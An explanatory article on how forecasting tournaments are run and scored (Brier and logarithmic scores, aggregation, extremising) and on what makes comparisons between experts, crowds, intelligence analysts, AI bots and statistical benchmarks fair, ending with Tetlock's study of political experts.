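# Forecasting tournaments as a test of expert judgement against crowds, intelligence analysts and statistical benchmarks

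## How a forecasting tournament works and how forecasts are scored

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same set of questions about the future, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. The questions usually concern events weeks or months away, such as whether a government will fall or what petrol will cost in April. Weather forecasters developed the most common scoring method in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers in politics and intelligence later adopted it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that recruited thousands of volunteers, won it.

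Tournament forecasters give probabilities as numbers because phrases like "a fair chance" mean different things to different people, and scoring one would require guessing the number its writer had in mind. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts a case from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

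### From a question to an outcome

One question in Mellers and colleagues is "Will Bashar al-Assad be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016?" Its drafter has to decide whether a resignation or a death in office counts as an ousting, and whose reports will count as proof. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, include a check that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders. The drafter imagines putting the question to a clairvoyant, and rewords it if the clairvoyant would hesitate over the answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, and the guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

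A narrow question may miss what people wanted to know. GJ Open is a public site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Its rules, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, acknowledge this problem, and the site deliberately keeps some looser questions.

Each question also needs a resolution source, where the organisers will look up the answer. When Metaculus asked for the average US price of regular petrol in April 2026, it settled the question at $4.103 from figures on eia.gov, a government statistics site. GJ Open generally relies on credible news reports where no official statistic exists.

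The question must also specify the deadline's time zone and whether the date of the event or the date of the news counts. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a case where this was unclear. On June 1, 2026, the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold bitcoin during the previous week. A student bought contracts on Polymarket, a commercial betting platform, that he expected to pay out if Strategy had sold any bitcoin by May 31. Polymarket then announced that the news had to be out by the end of May 31, and he lost $35,000. GJ Open generally uses the date of the event, so the question would probably have had the opposite answer there.

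A single ambiguous verb can make a question hard to resolve. Adams (2026) reports in *It's Not On The House* that about $57 million in trading depended on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone. Organisers can void questions with this kind of problem. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament it ran in early 2026.

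### The Brier score

Participants can usually revise their forecasts as often as they like while a question is open. Once it closes, the organisers compare each person's forecasts with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Its simplest form, for a yes/no question, is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

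Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on three invented questions:

| Question | Outcome | Ana says | Ana's score | Ben says | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the president lose office by the deadline? | No (0) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Will the two states sign the treaty? | Yes (1) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Will oil pass $100 a barrel? | No (0) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
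| Average | | | 0.137 | | 0.220 |

Ben came closer on two questions out of three and still has the worse score, because squaring makes one confident miss expensive. (Three questions are of course far too few to tell who is the better forecaster.)

Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no". GJ Open gives the example of a 70% forecast for an event that happened, which scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. The short form counts only the first term and gives 0.09. On yes/no questions the original score is always double the short-form score, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. IARPA's tournament used the original formula, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs its own forecasting studies, uses the short form.

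The two scales are easy to mix up. Mellers and colleagues write out the two-term formula for a forecaster who gave Assad a 60% chance of staying in power, then print scores of 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he fell. Their formula gives 0.32 and 0.72. This kind of error doesn't affect percentage comparisons, since a score 30% lower on one scale is 30% lower on the other, but it doubles or halves a gap stated in points.

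A Brier score is hard to interpret even when the scale is known. As a reference point, Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that a person who always speaks with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the original scale, or 0.16 on the short one. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the short form into a percentage called the "Brier Index" by subtracting the square root of the score from 1. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, which a forecaster would get by saying 70% for every event that happened and 30% for every event that did not.

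GJ Open scores each day separately, carrying the last forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, and then averages the daily scores. Suppose the question about the president stays open for 100 days, and Ana says 40% for the first 60 and 10% for the rest. Her score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.10. If she had moved to 10% 30 days sooner, it would have been 0.055. The daily average therefore depends on how closely people follow the news as well as how well they judge it. IARPA's tournament averaged the days within each question and then averaged across questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that this gave a question open for months the same weight as one open for a week.

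### Why honesty pays, and the logarithmic score

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by choosing numbers to suit the scoring method. His score gives them no reason to, because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best (lowest) score on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f. Her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p.

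Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. One such rule scores each forecaster by the probability she put on whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly reports a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average, while one who lowers the figure to 5% scores 0.80.

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best average score, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first. If only the winner gets a prize, a middling forecaster may benefit from gambling on extreme probabilities. Averaging scores across days can also reward dishonest forecasts. For example, a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can close early only if the answer is Yes. If days after closing don't count, early forecasts carry more weight when the landing happens than when it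 doesn't, so forecasters gain by starting with a higher probability than they believe. Metaculus corrects for this by scoring the remaining days as zero. IARPA and GJ Open average over only the open days, without this correction.

Metaculus bases its scores on another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Ana averages −0.46 on her three questions and Ben −0.61, the same order as before. The two rules treat near-certain forecasts differently. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst Brier score on a single question is 1 or 2, depending on the version.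 Metaculus prevents infinite scores by limiting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can earn a poor score in two quite different ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events occur: of all the things she calls 60% likely, about 60% should happen. Discrimination is how well her forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Take 100 questions on which 30 of the events occur, and three invented forecasters (scores on the 0-to-1 scale):

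| Forecaster | Forecasts and results | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | Says 30% to all 100; 30 happen | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Dev | Says 10% to 60, of which 6 happen; says 60% to 40, of which 24 happen | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Eli | Sorts the questions as Dev does, but says 0% and 90% | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.192 |

Cara is perfectly calibrated but of little use to anyone who needs to know which events to prepare for. Eli knows as much as Dev but scores worse because of overconfidence. Merkle and Hartman set out the identity that relates the columns, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency, as Cara does. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

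The identity works best when all the questions concern one kind of event, such as rain. On a mixture of elections, epidemics and oil prices, the share of "yes" outcomes depends partly on how the drafter phrased each question, so the two components change with the phrasing, although the Brier score itself does not.

### Scores relative to other participants

A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were, so a forecaster who answers only easy ones will score well. Many tournaments therefore compare each person with others on the same question. GJ Open subtracts the median participant's Brier score from the forecaster's own and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which she had an active forecast, so a negative result means she beat the median. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. With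 only two contestants, the first one's score is 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities that the first and second gave to what happened. Ana beats Ben by 125 points on the oil question, loses to him by about 41 on each of the others, and finishes ahead by an average of almost 15 points per question.

Peer scores on any question sum to zero across participants. They rank people within a tournament, but the same score takes more skill to earn against strong opponents than against weak ones, so scores from different tournaments are not comparable.

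### Combining many forecasts into one

Most comparisons between experts and crowds involve an aggregate forecast, a single probability computed from many people's forecasts. The two main ways to produce one are prediction polls and prediction markets. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. In a prediction market, they trade contracts on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins a US presidential election and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% expects to make $0.10 on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up.

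In a continuous double auction, the classic design for a prediction market, a forecaster who wants to buy shares needs another trader willing to sell, who may be hard to find when few people take part. A logarithmic market scoring rule avoids this problem by using an automated market maker that always quotes a price. On a contract worth $100, the price of Yes is 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares traded and b sets how sharply the price responds to trades. With b at 250, the Good Judgment Project's setting, buying 100 Yes shares in a market with no earlier trades moves the price from $50 to $59.87.

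In a prediction market, people gain influence by staking more money (often play money), whereas in a poll the organisers decide how much weight each forecaster gets. In its final season, the Good Judgment Project gave the most accurate member of its ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median member.

The simplest formulas for a poll are the mean and the median. If five people say 0.25, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the mean is 0.70 and the median 0.80, because the lone doubter drags the mean down. Either figure often turns out too cautious. The usual remedy is extremising, which moves the aggregate closer to 0 or 1 with the formula

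p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the aggregate and a is a number greater than 1. With p = 0.70 and a = 1.5, the result is 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.164), or 0.78.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why aggregated forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. First, someone who should say 0.99 can err upwards by only 0.01 but downwards by much more, so random error pulls the mean towards the middle. This has little effect on the median. Second, forecasters know that they lack some of the evidence and shade their numbers towards 0.5 to allow for it, which affects both the mean and the median. If five people each say 0.6 for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons could be much more confident than 0.6.

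That argument depends on the reasons being different. Five people who have all read the same article have no extra evidence to pool, and extremising would only make their forecast overconfident. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were already much too extreme. Organisers therefore estimate a from earlier questions. Atanasov and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite teams in its last season.

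The formula also treats 0.5 as the neutral point, which is often wrong. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 30% forecast there is already three times the usual rate, but with a = 1.5 the formula lowers it to 22%, closer to the average.

### The groups and the simplest benchmarks

Studies of forecasting compare several kinds of people, and the labels overlap. Members of the public are recruited without regard to forecasting skill or expertise. Generalist forecasters forecast across many subjects without professional expertise in them. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers mostly fit this description, but they needed at least a bachelor's degree. Superforecasters are chosen for top past accuracy, and were originally the top 2% of that project's forecasters each year. Domain experts have professional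 or scholarly expertise in the subject of the question, so an epidemiologist is an expert on influenza but a generalist on elections. Intelligence analysts assess foreign events for a government, sometimes with secret information. Some US analysts have forecast on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a classified play-money market open to US intelligence staff.

A forecaster can beat other people and still do badly, so researchers also use statistical benchmarks, which are forecasts produced by a fixed rule or model. The simplest gives every possible answer the same probability. It scores 0.5 on the original Brier scale for yes/no questions, and a little more when some questions have three or more options. Kokotajlo puts its score at 0.53 for one year of IARPA's questions. A "no change" rule predicts that Assad will stay in power, or that petrol will cost the same next month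 as it costs now. A trend rule predicts next month's price by adding last month's rise to the current price.

A base-rate rule forecasts an event using how often such events have happened before. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Saying 30% every time scores 0.42 on the original scale, but nobody knows the 30% figure in advance, and a forecaster relying on an older record of 20% would have scored 0.44. A fair base rate has to come from data available when the forecast was due. Even so, the rule can score respectably. About 70% of the yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve to No, so a person who answered 30% to every one without reading it would score about 0.21 on the short scale, against 0.25 for someone who always answered 50%.

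## What makes a comparison between groups of forecasters fair

A lower Brier score means that a group's forecasts were closer to the outcomes, but not necessarily that its members were better forecasters, because the groups may have differed in size, answered different questions, or answered at different times. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with generalists. Only one compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. Others had too few experts to produce a good aggregate, or used experts who had goals besides accuracy.

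### Crowds against individuals

Averaging lowers squared error even when nobody in the crowd is especially good. Suppose n people give forecasts f₁ to fₙ with average c, and the outcome is o. Each person's error has two parts, fᵢ − o = (fᵢ − c) + (c − o), and squaring it gives

(fᵢ − o)² = (fᵢ − c)² + 2(fᵢ − c)(c − o) + (c − o)²

Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the forecasts and their own average sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

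(c − o)² = average of (fᵢ − o)² − average of (fᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. The average forecast therefore has a smaller squared error than individual forecasts have on average whenever people disagree.

If three people give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The variance of their forecasts is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 = 0.027. The crowd's forecast is their mean, 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09, which equals the average individual error minus the variance (0.117 − 0.027). The best forecaster in the group still has a smaller error than the crowd, at 0.01.

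More disagreement does not always help. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that a more diverse crowd does better only if its average error is the same, and adding diverse opinions often raises the average error. If a fourth person says 0.1, the variance more than triples, to 0.088, but the crowd's squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.20.

Size matters as well. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, gives the expected squared error of an average of n people as

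B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

where B is the bias they share, V is the variance of one person's errors and C is the covariance between two people's errors. For probabilities, it makes sense to measure errors from the true probability, since the rest of the expected Brier score is the same for everyone. Suppose nobody is biased, C is 0.004, and a typical expert misses by 0.15 while a typical volunteer misses by 0.20:

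| Group | V | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 expert | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 1 volunteer | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 3 experts | 0.0225 | 0.0102 |
| 3 volunteers | 0.0400 | 0.0160 |
| 100 volunteers | 0.0400 | 0.0044 |

The 100 volunteers have less than half the error of the three experts, although any one of them is a worse forecaster than any of the experts. A large crowd can therefore beat a few experts without containing better forecasters. That may be all a ministry needs to know if it is choosing between hiring three experts and polling a hundred volunteers. To learn who forecasts better, it would have to compare equal numbers. (A bigger crowd also has a limit: as n grows, the error falls towards B² + C, because averaging can't remove mistakes that everyone shares.)

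### Different formulas for combining forecasts

Even when the groups are the same size, the formula used to combine their forecasts can determine which group scores better. For the five forecasts in the earlier extremising example, the mean was 0.70, the median 0.80 and the extremised mean 0.78. If the event happens, these score 0.090, 0.040 and 0.048, where lower is better. If researchers used the mean of the experts' forecasts and the median of the crowd's, the crowd would appear more than twice as good even if both groups had given identical forecasts.

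*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls, on 261 events over two seasons. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But polls could also beat the markets, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so a better formula than the simple mean reversed the ranking. Comparing an expert market with a volunteer poll therefore means comparing two systems as well as two groups of people. Atanasov and colleagues separated the two by running each system with a large ordinary crowd and a small elite one, and found that the small elite crowds did better.

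### Picking the winner after the fact

Researchers often try many formulas and report the one that scored best, so its score overstates how good it is. If 20 equally good formulas had scores that varied independently by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them would on average look about 0.019 better than it really is. The inflation is smaller for real formulas, which usually share most of their luck because they use the same forecasts.

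technicalities and colleagues raise this problem about the best-known comparison, in which volunteers' forecasts scored 34.7% better than those of US intelligence analysts, because the researchers selected the volunteers' formula after seeing the results. The researchers replied that several of their other formulas came within 2% of it. That is a good answer to the charge of lucky selection, but it doesn't deal with the fact that the analysts' forecasts came from a market.

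Selecting people after the fact is riskier, because there are more of them and they make different mistakes. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors in estimating probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won. The best all gave nearly the true probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants scored higher because they happened to err in the right direction on most questions.

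The result is weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. When typical errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters won more often, but less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err together. Still, the simulation is a good reason not to pick the top forecasters from a leaderboard and then cite their scores on the same questions as evidence of skill.

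The remedy is to select forecasters by their performance on one set of questions and compare them on another. For its contest between professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") in spring 2026, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their performance on questions that the professionals had not answered. It also used the same method to combine the forecasts within each team.

### Which questions people answer, and when

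On many platforms, participants choose their questions. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for a 40% chance but only 0.0475 for a 5% chance. Two people who know every probability exactly can have scores that differ by a factor of five because they answered different questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that skipping questions can be the best strategy. Someone whose average is 0.09, for example, can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly.

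Comparing each person with the crowd on the same question removes much, but not all, of this problem. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and it does not happen. A forecaster who said 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, so answering the question lowers the average margin of someone who usually beats the crowd by 0.05.

Participants can also exploit the crowd-error identity by copying the crowd's forecast. In the three-person example above, a fourth person who knew nothing about the subject but entered the average of 0.7 would score 0.09, against 0.117 for the typical participant. Sempere and Lawsen thought in 2021 that someone who copied the crowd's median on every question could reach Metaculus' top 100 within a few months. If one group can see the other's forecasts, its score partly reflects the other group's skill. Metaculus therefore hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

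Timing can matter as much as the choice of questions. Suppose a president has a 40% chance of losing office within 100 days, with the same risk each day. A forecaster who knows this says 40% on the first day and expects a score of 0.24. Another forecaster with the same knowledge waits until day 90. If the president is still in office, the remaining risk is 1 − 0.6^(10/100), or about 5%, and she expects a score of 0.047. Her expected score is better because she has more evidence, although she is no more skilled.

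One way to make a comparison fair is to use everybody's forecasts from the same day. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the forecasts in place 30 days before each question resolved, then repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days. Small differences in timing can remain even in careful designs. Metaculus' professionals had three days for each question, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period, so they could use slightly more recent news.

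### Questions that can resolve early

A daily average that covers only the days a question was open is not a proper scoring rule, as the Moon-landing question showed. Forecasters can score much better under it by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

Sempere and Lawsen use a question that is due to stay open for a year. The event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, which would close the question at once. Otherwise it will not happen at all. A forecaster says f for the first two weeks and, if nothing happens, 0% for the other 50. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, so her score is (1 − f)². If it does not, they are only 2/52 of its life, and her score is (2/52)f². Her expected score is

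0.1 × (1 − f)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × f²

The forecaster's expected score is lowest when she reports f = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. Reporting 74% instead of the 10% she believes lowers her expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. In general, if p is the true probability and w is the early period's share of the question's full length, the best report is p/(p + (1 − p)w), which exceeds p whenever w is less than 1.

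With Metaculus' correction, which counts the remaining days as zero, the factor 2/52 multiplies both terms and the best report returns to 10%.

This affects comparisons between groups because a project can tune its formula to the flawed score without intending to cheat. Sempere and Lawsen give a case in which raising an accurate 60% forecast to 75% improves the daily average from 0.168 to 0.150, though it would worsen a proper score. Some of the apparent benefit of extremising could come from this flaw, although they guess that the effect is small. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, told them that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the tournament but that other participants had voted not to fix it. People trading in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule did not face the same incentive, so a difference in accuracy between such a market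 and a poll may partly reflect their different incentives.

### Unequal information and other goals

Better information improves a forecaster's score even when their judgement is no better. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and two forecasters who reason perfectly give the probability of two heads. The first sees neither toss, says 25%, and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. The second sees the first toss, says 0% after tails or 50% after heads, and has an expected score of 0.125.

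If analysts with secret reports forecast better than volunteers with newspapers, the reports may explain the difference. If the volunteers do better, unequal information can't be the reason, and the result is stronger than it would have been with equal access, provided the secret reports were relevant to the questions.

Experts may also have reasons to give numbers they don't believe. Suppose an analyst's managers blame her nine times as heavily for missing an attack as for a false alarm. If the blame grows with the square of her error, her expected blame is proportional to 9p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², where p is her belief and f her report. She minimises it by reporting 9p/(9p + 1 − p), so if she believes there is a 10% chance of attack, she reports 50%. This worsens her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.25. Comparing her score with a volunteer's would measure the incentives of her job as much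 as her judgement.

Tournament players also have goals other than accuracy, such as finishing near the top. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster in a contest with five questions and about 30 entrants. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her answers. Satopää and colleagues suspect something similar among real superforecasters, whose forecasts were too close to zero in roughly the last ten days before questions resolved.

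### How many questions are enough

A comparison can meet all these conditions and still have too few questions to separate skill from luck. In MacKay (2025), *Who has the best probabilities?*, a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on events with a true probability of 50% has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay also gives an upper limit of d/√N for the standard deviation of the gap between two real people's average Brier scores over N questions, where d is the typical difference between their forecasts. With d = 0.1 and N = 100, the limit is 0.01, so a gap much below 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

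The spring 2026 contest between Metaculus' professionals and bots shows how large a study needs to be when the contestants are close. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question on a logarithmic score, over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval extended about 3.62 points either side, so it included zero. An interval of this kind is about 1.98 standard errors wide on each side, which gives

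standard error = 3.62/1.98 ≈ 1.82

spread per question = 1.82 × √99 ≈ 18 points

The gap between the teams on a single question therefore typically varied by about 18 points, more than 14 times the average lead. Suppose that the true lead is 1.25 points, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided 5% test. (This chance is the study's power.) The test requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, and an 80% chance of reaching that threshold requires another 0.84. The number of questions is then

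N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.15/1.25)² ≈ 1,650

Reliably confirming such a lead would take nearly 17 contests of the same size. With 99 questions, the chance of confirming it was only about 10%, so the lack of a significant difference is very weak evidence that the teams were equal. A contest of that size could reliably detect a lead of about 5 points. The number of questions needed falls with the square of the lead, so a lead twice as large needs a quarter as many.

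These calculations already benefit from both teams answering the same questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI forecasters, explains that hard questions worsen everyone's scores, so much of the variation cancels out when researchers subtract one team's score from the other's. The teams' separate confidence intervals can therefore overlap even when the paired comparison shows a clear difference.

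Correlated questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Five questions about the same election may all depend on one surprise, and a team that misjudges it will lose all five. If questions come in groups of m, and the score gaps between teams have correlation r within each group, then N questions are worth N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 100 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 33 independent ones. *ForecastBench* treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could overstate its confidence, though it draws them from many subjects to limit the problem.

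Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI research agents to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. Writing that many by hand is a lot of work, so automation makes large contests between AI systems much easier, but human forecasters would still need time to answer the questions.

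### Why one group beats another

Once a fair comparison has found a real difference, researchers will want to know where it came from. Satopää and colleagues divide it into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's variation that tracks what will happen, and noise is the part that does not. They explain the idea with the two coin tosses, to which the table adds expected Brier scores:

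| Forecaster | Probability of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | 25% | 0.188 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Is biased: thinks heads has a 60% chance | 36% | 0.200 |
| Is noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The informed and noisy forecasters give the same two numbers equally often. Only by comparing many forecasts with outcomes can researchers tell them apart.

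For real questions, the model assumes a hidden variable Z, the sum of everything that bears on the event. The event happens if Z is above zero. Each forecaster works from an imperfect version of Z, called Z₀. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z₀ and Z. Information is their covariance, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is the remaining variance in Z₀. The forecaster doesn't notice her own bias or noise, and reports Φ(Z₀/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a value on the normal curve into a probability.

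The model then estimates how much the Brier score would change if one group had the other's bias, information or noise. The estimate for each depends on the order in which the three are changed, so Satopää and colleagues average over all six orders.

One study used a statistical model to compare forecasts on 140 questions from IARPA's tournament by superforecasters and by ordinary teams trained in probability. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.08, against 0.14 for the ordinary teams. Lower noise accounted for a reduction equal to 16.9% of the ordinary teams' score, lower bias for 10.0% and better information for 6.4%. On this analysis, superforecasters do well mainly because they are consistent, and less because they spot clues others miss. The evidence for lower noise was overwhelming, but the estimated probability that superforecasters were less biased was only 73%.

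The three figures add up to 33%, while the scores differ by about 40%. The figures sum to the difference implied by the fitted model, not the observed difference, as *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) explains in applying the method to AI forecasters. In that paper, the implied and observed differences were only one or two percentage points apart. "Noise" is also a broad category here, which includes overconfidence, and Satopää and colleagues accept that it could absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out.

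The division is useful because each part suggests a different remedy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in a companion study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If a crowd beats a few experts because its forecasts are less noisy, adding more experts might close the gap, but averaging more experts will not correct for bias unless their biases differ.

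### A checklist for fair comparisons

A comparison is good evidence about who forecasts better if:

- Both groups answer the same questions, and nobody can improve their score by skipping some.
- The forecasts date from the same day, and neither group can copy the other.
- Researchers combine equal numbers of forecasts from each group, using the same formula.
- They choose the formula and the contestants before seeing the outcomes, or on separate questions.
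- Both groups have the same information, or the study sets out to test the value of the extra information.
- Both groups know the scoring rule, which is proper even if a question resolves early, and have no stronger reason to report something else.
- There are enough independent questions to detect a difference of the size that matters.

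## Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts

Philip Tetlock's study gave political experts their poor reputation as forecasters. It began long before IARPA's tournament, in the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He started collecting forecasts he could later check, and after about twenty years he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

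*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Big Think gives a figure of 82,361, which probably counts each probability separately, since most questions asked for three. Tetlock recruited the experts from academia, government and think tanks, he says in "Quantifying the Unquantifiable", the first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

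Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, the outcomes for a government at the next election might be losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it, and those for GDP growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Most forecasts looked one to five years ahead. The experts also answered questions outside their own fields, where Tetlock called them "dilettantes". A group of Berkeley undergraduates represented people with no special knowledge.

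### The four statistical benchmarks

Tetlock also compared the experts with increasingly sophisticated rules and models. For example, the question might be which of the three growth bands a hypothetical country will be in next year, given that its economy grew by 4% last year.

The crudest rule, the "chimp" of popular summaries, gives each of the three outcomes of every question a probability of 33%. On the original Brier scale it always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so the rule is perfectly calibrated over a full set of questions, but it has no discrimination. An expert can beat it only by telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

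If growth in similar countries was low in 20 of the last 100 cases, middling in 50 and high in 30, the base-rate rule assigns those outcomes probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Its expected score is 0.62 if those frequencies persist.

Case-by-case extrapolation instead predicts that the country's own recent pattern will continue. Growth of 4% was in the top band, so the simplest version assigns that band a probability of 100%.

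The most sophisticated benchmark was a kind of time-series regression called a generalised autoregressive distributed lag model. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts a variable from its own past values, and "distributed lag" means that it also uses past values of other variables, often over several periods. A researcher estimates from old data how much weight each should get. Suppose the result is

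next year's growth = 1 + 0.5 × last year's growth − 0.2 × last year's interest rate

With growth of 4% and an interest rate of 5%, the equation predicts that growth will slow to 2%, a slowdown that extrapolation would miss. If the equation's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the probabilities are 40% for low growth, 49% for medium growth and 11% for high growth.

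| Benchmark | Forecast for the invented country (low / middle / high) | How Tetlock's experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 33% / 33% / 33% | Barely beat it |
| Base rates | 20% / 50% / 30% | Struggled to beat it |
| Extrapolation | 0% / 0% / 100% | Lost to it |
| Time-series regression | 40% / 49% / 11% | Lost by a wide margin |

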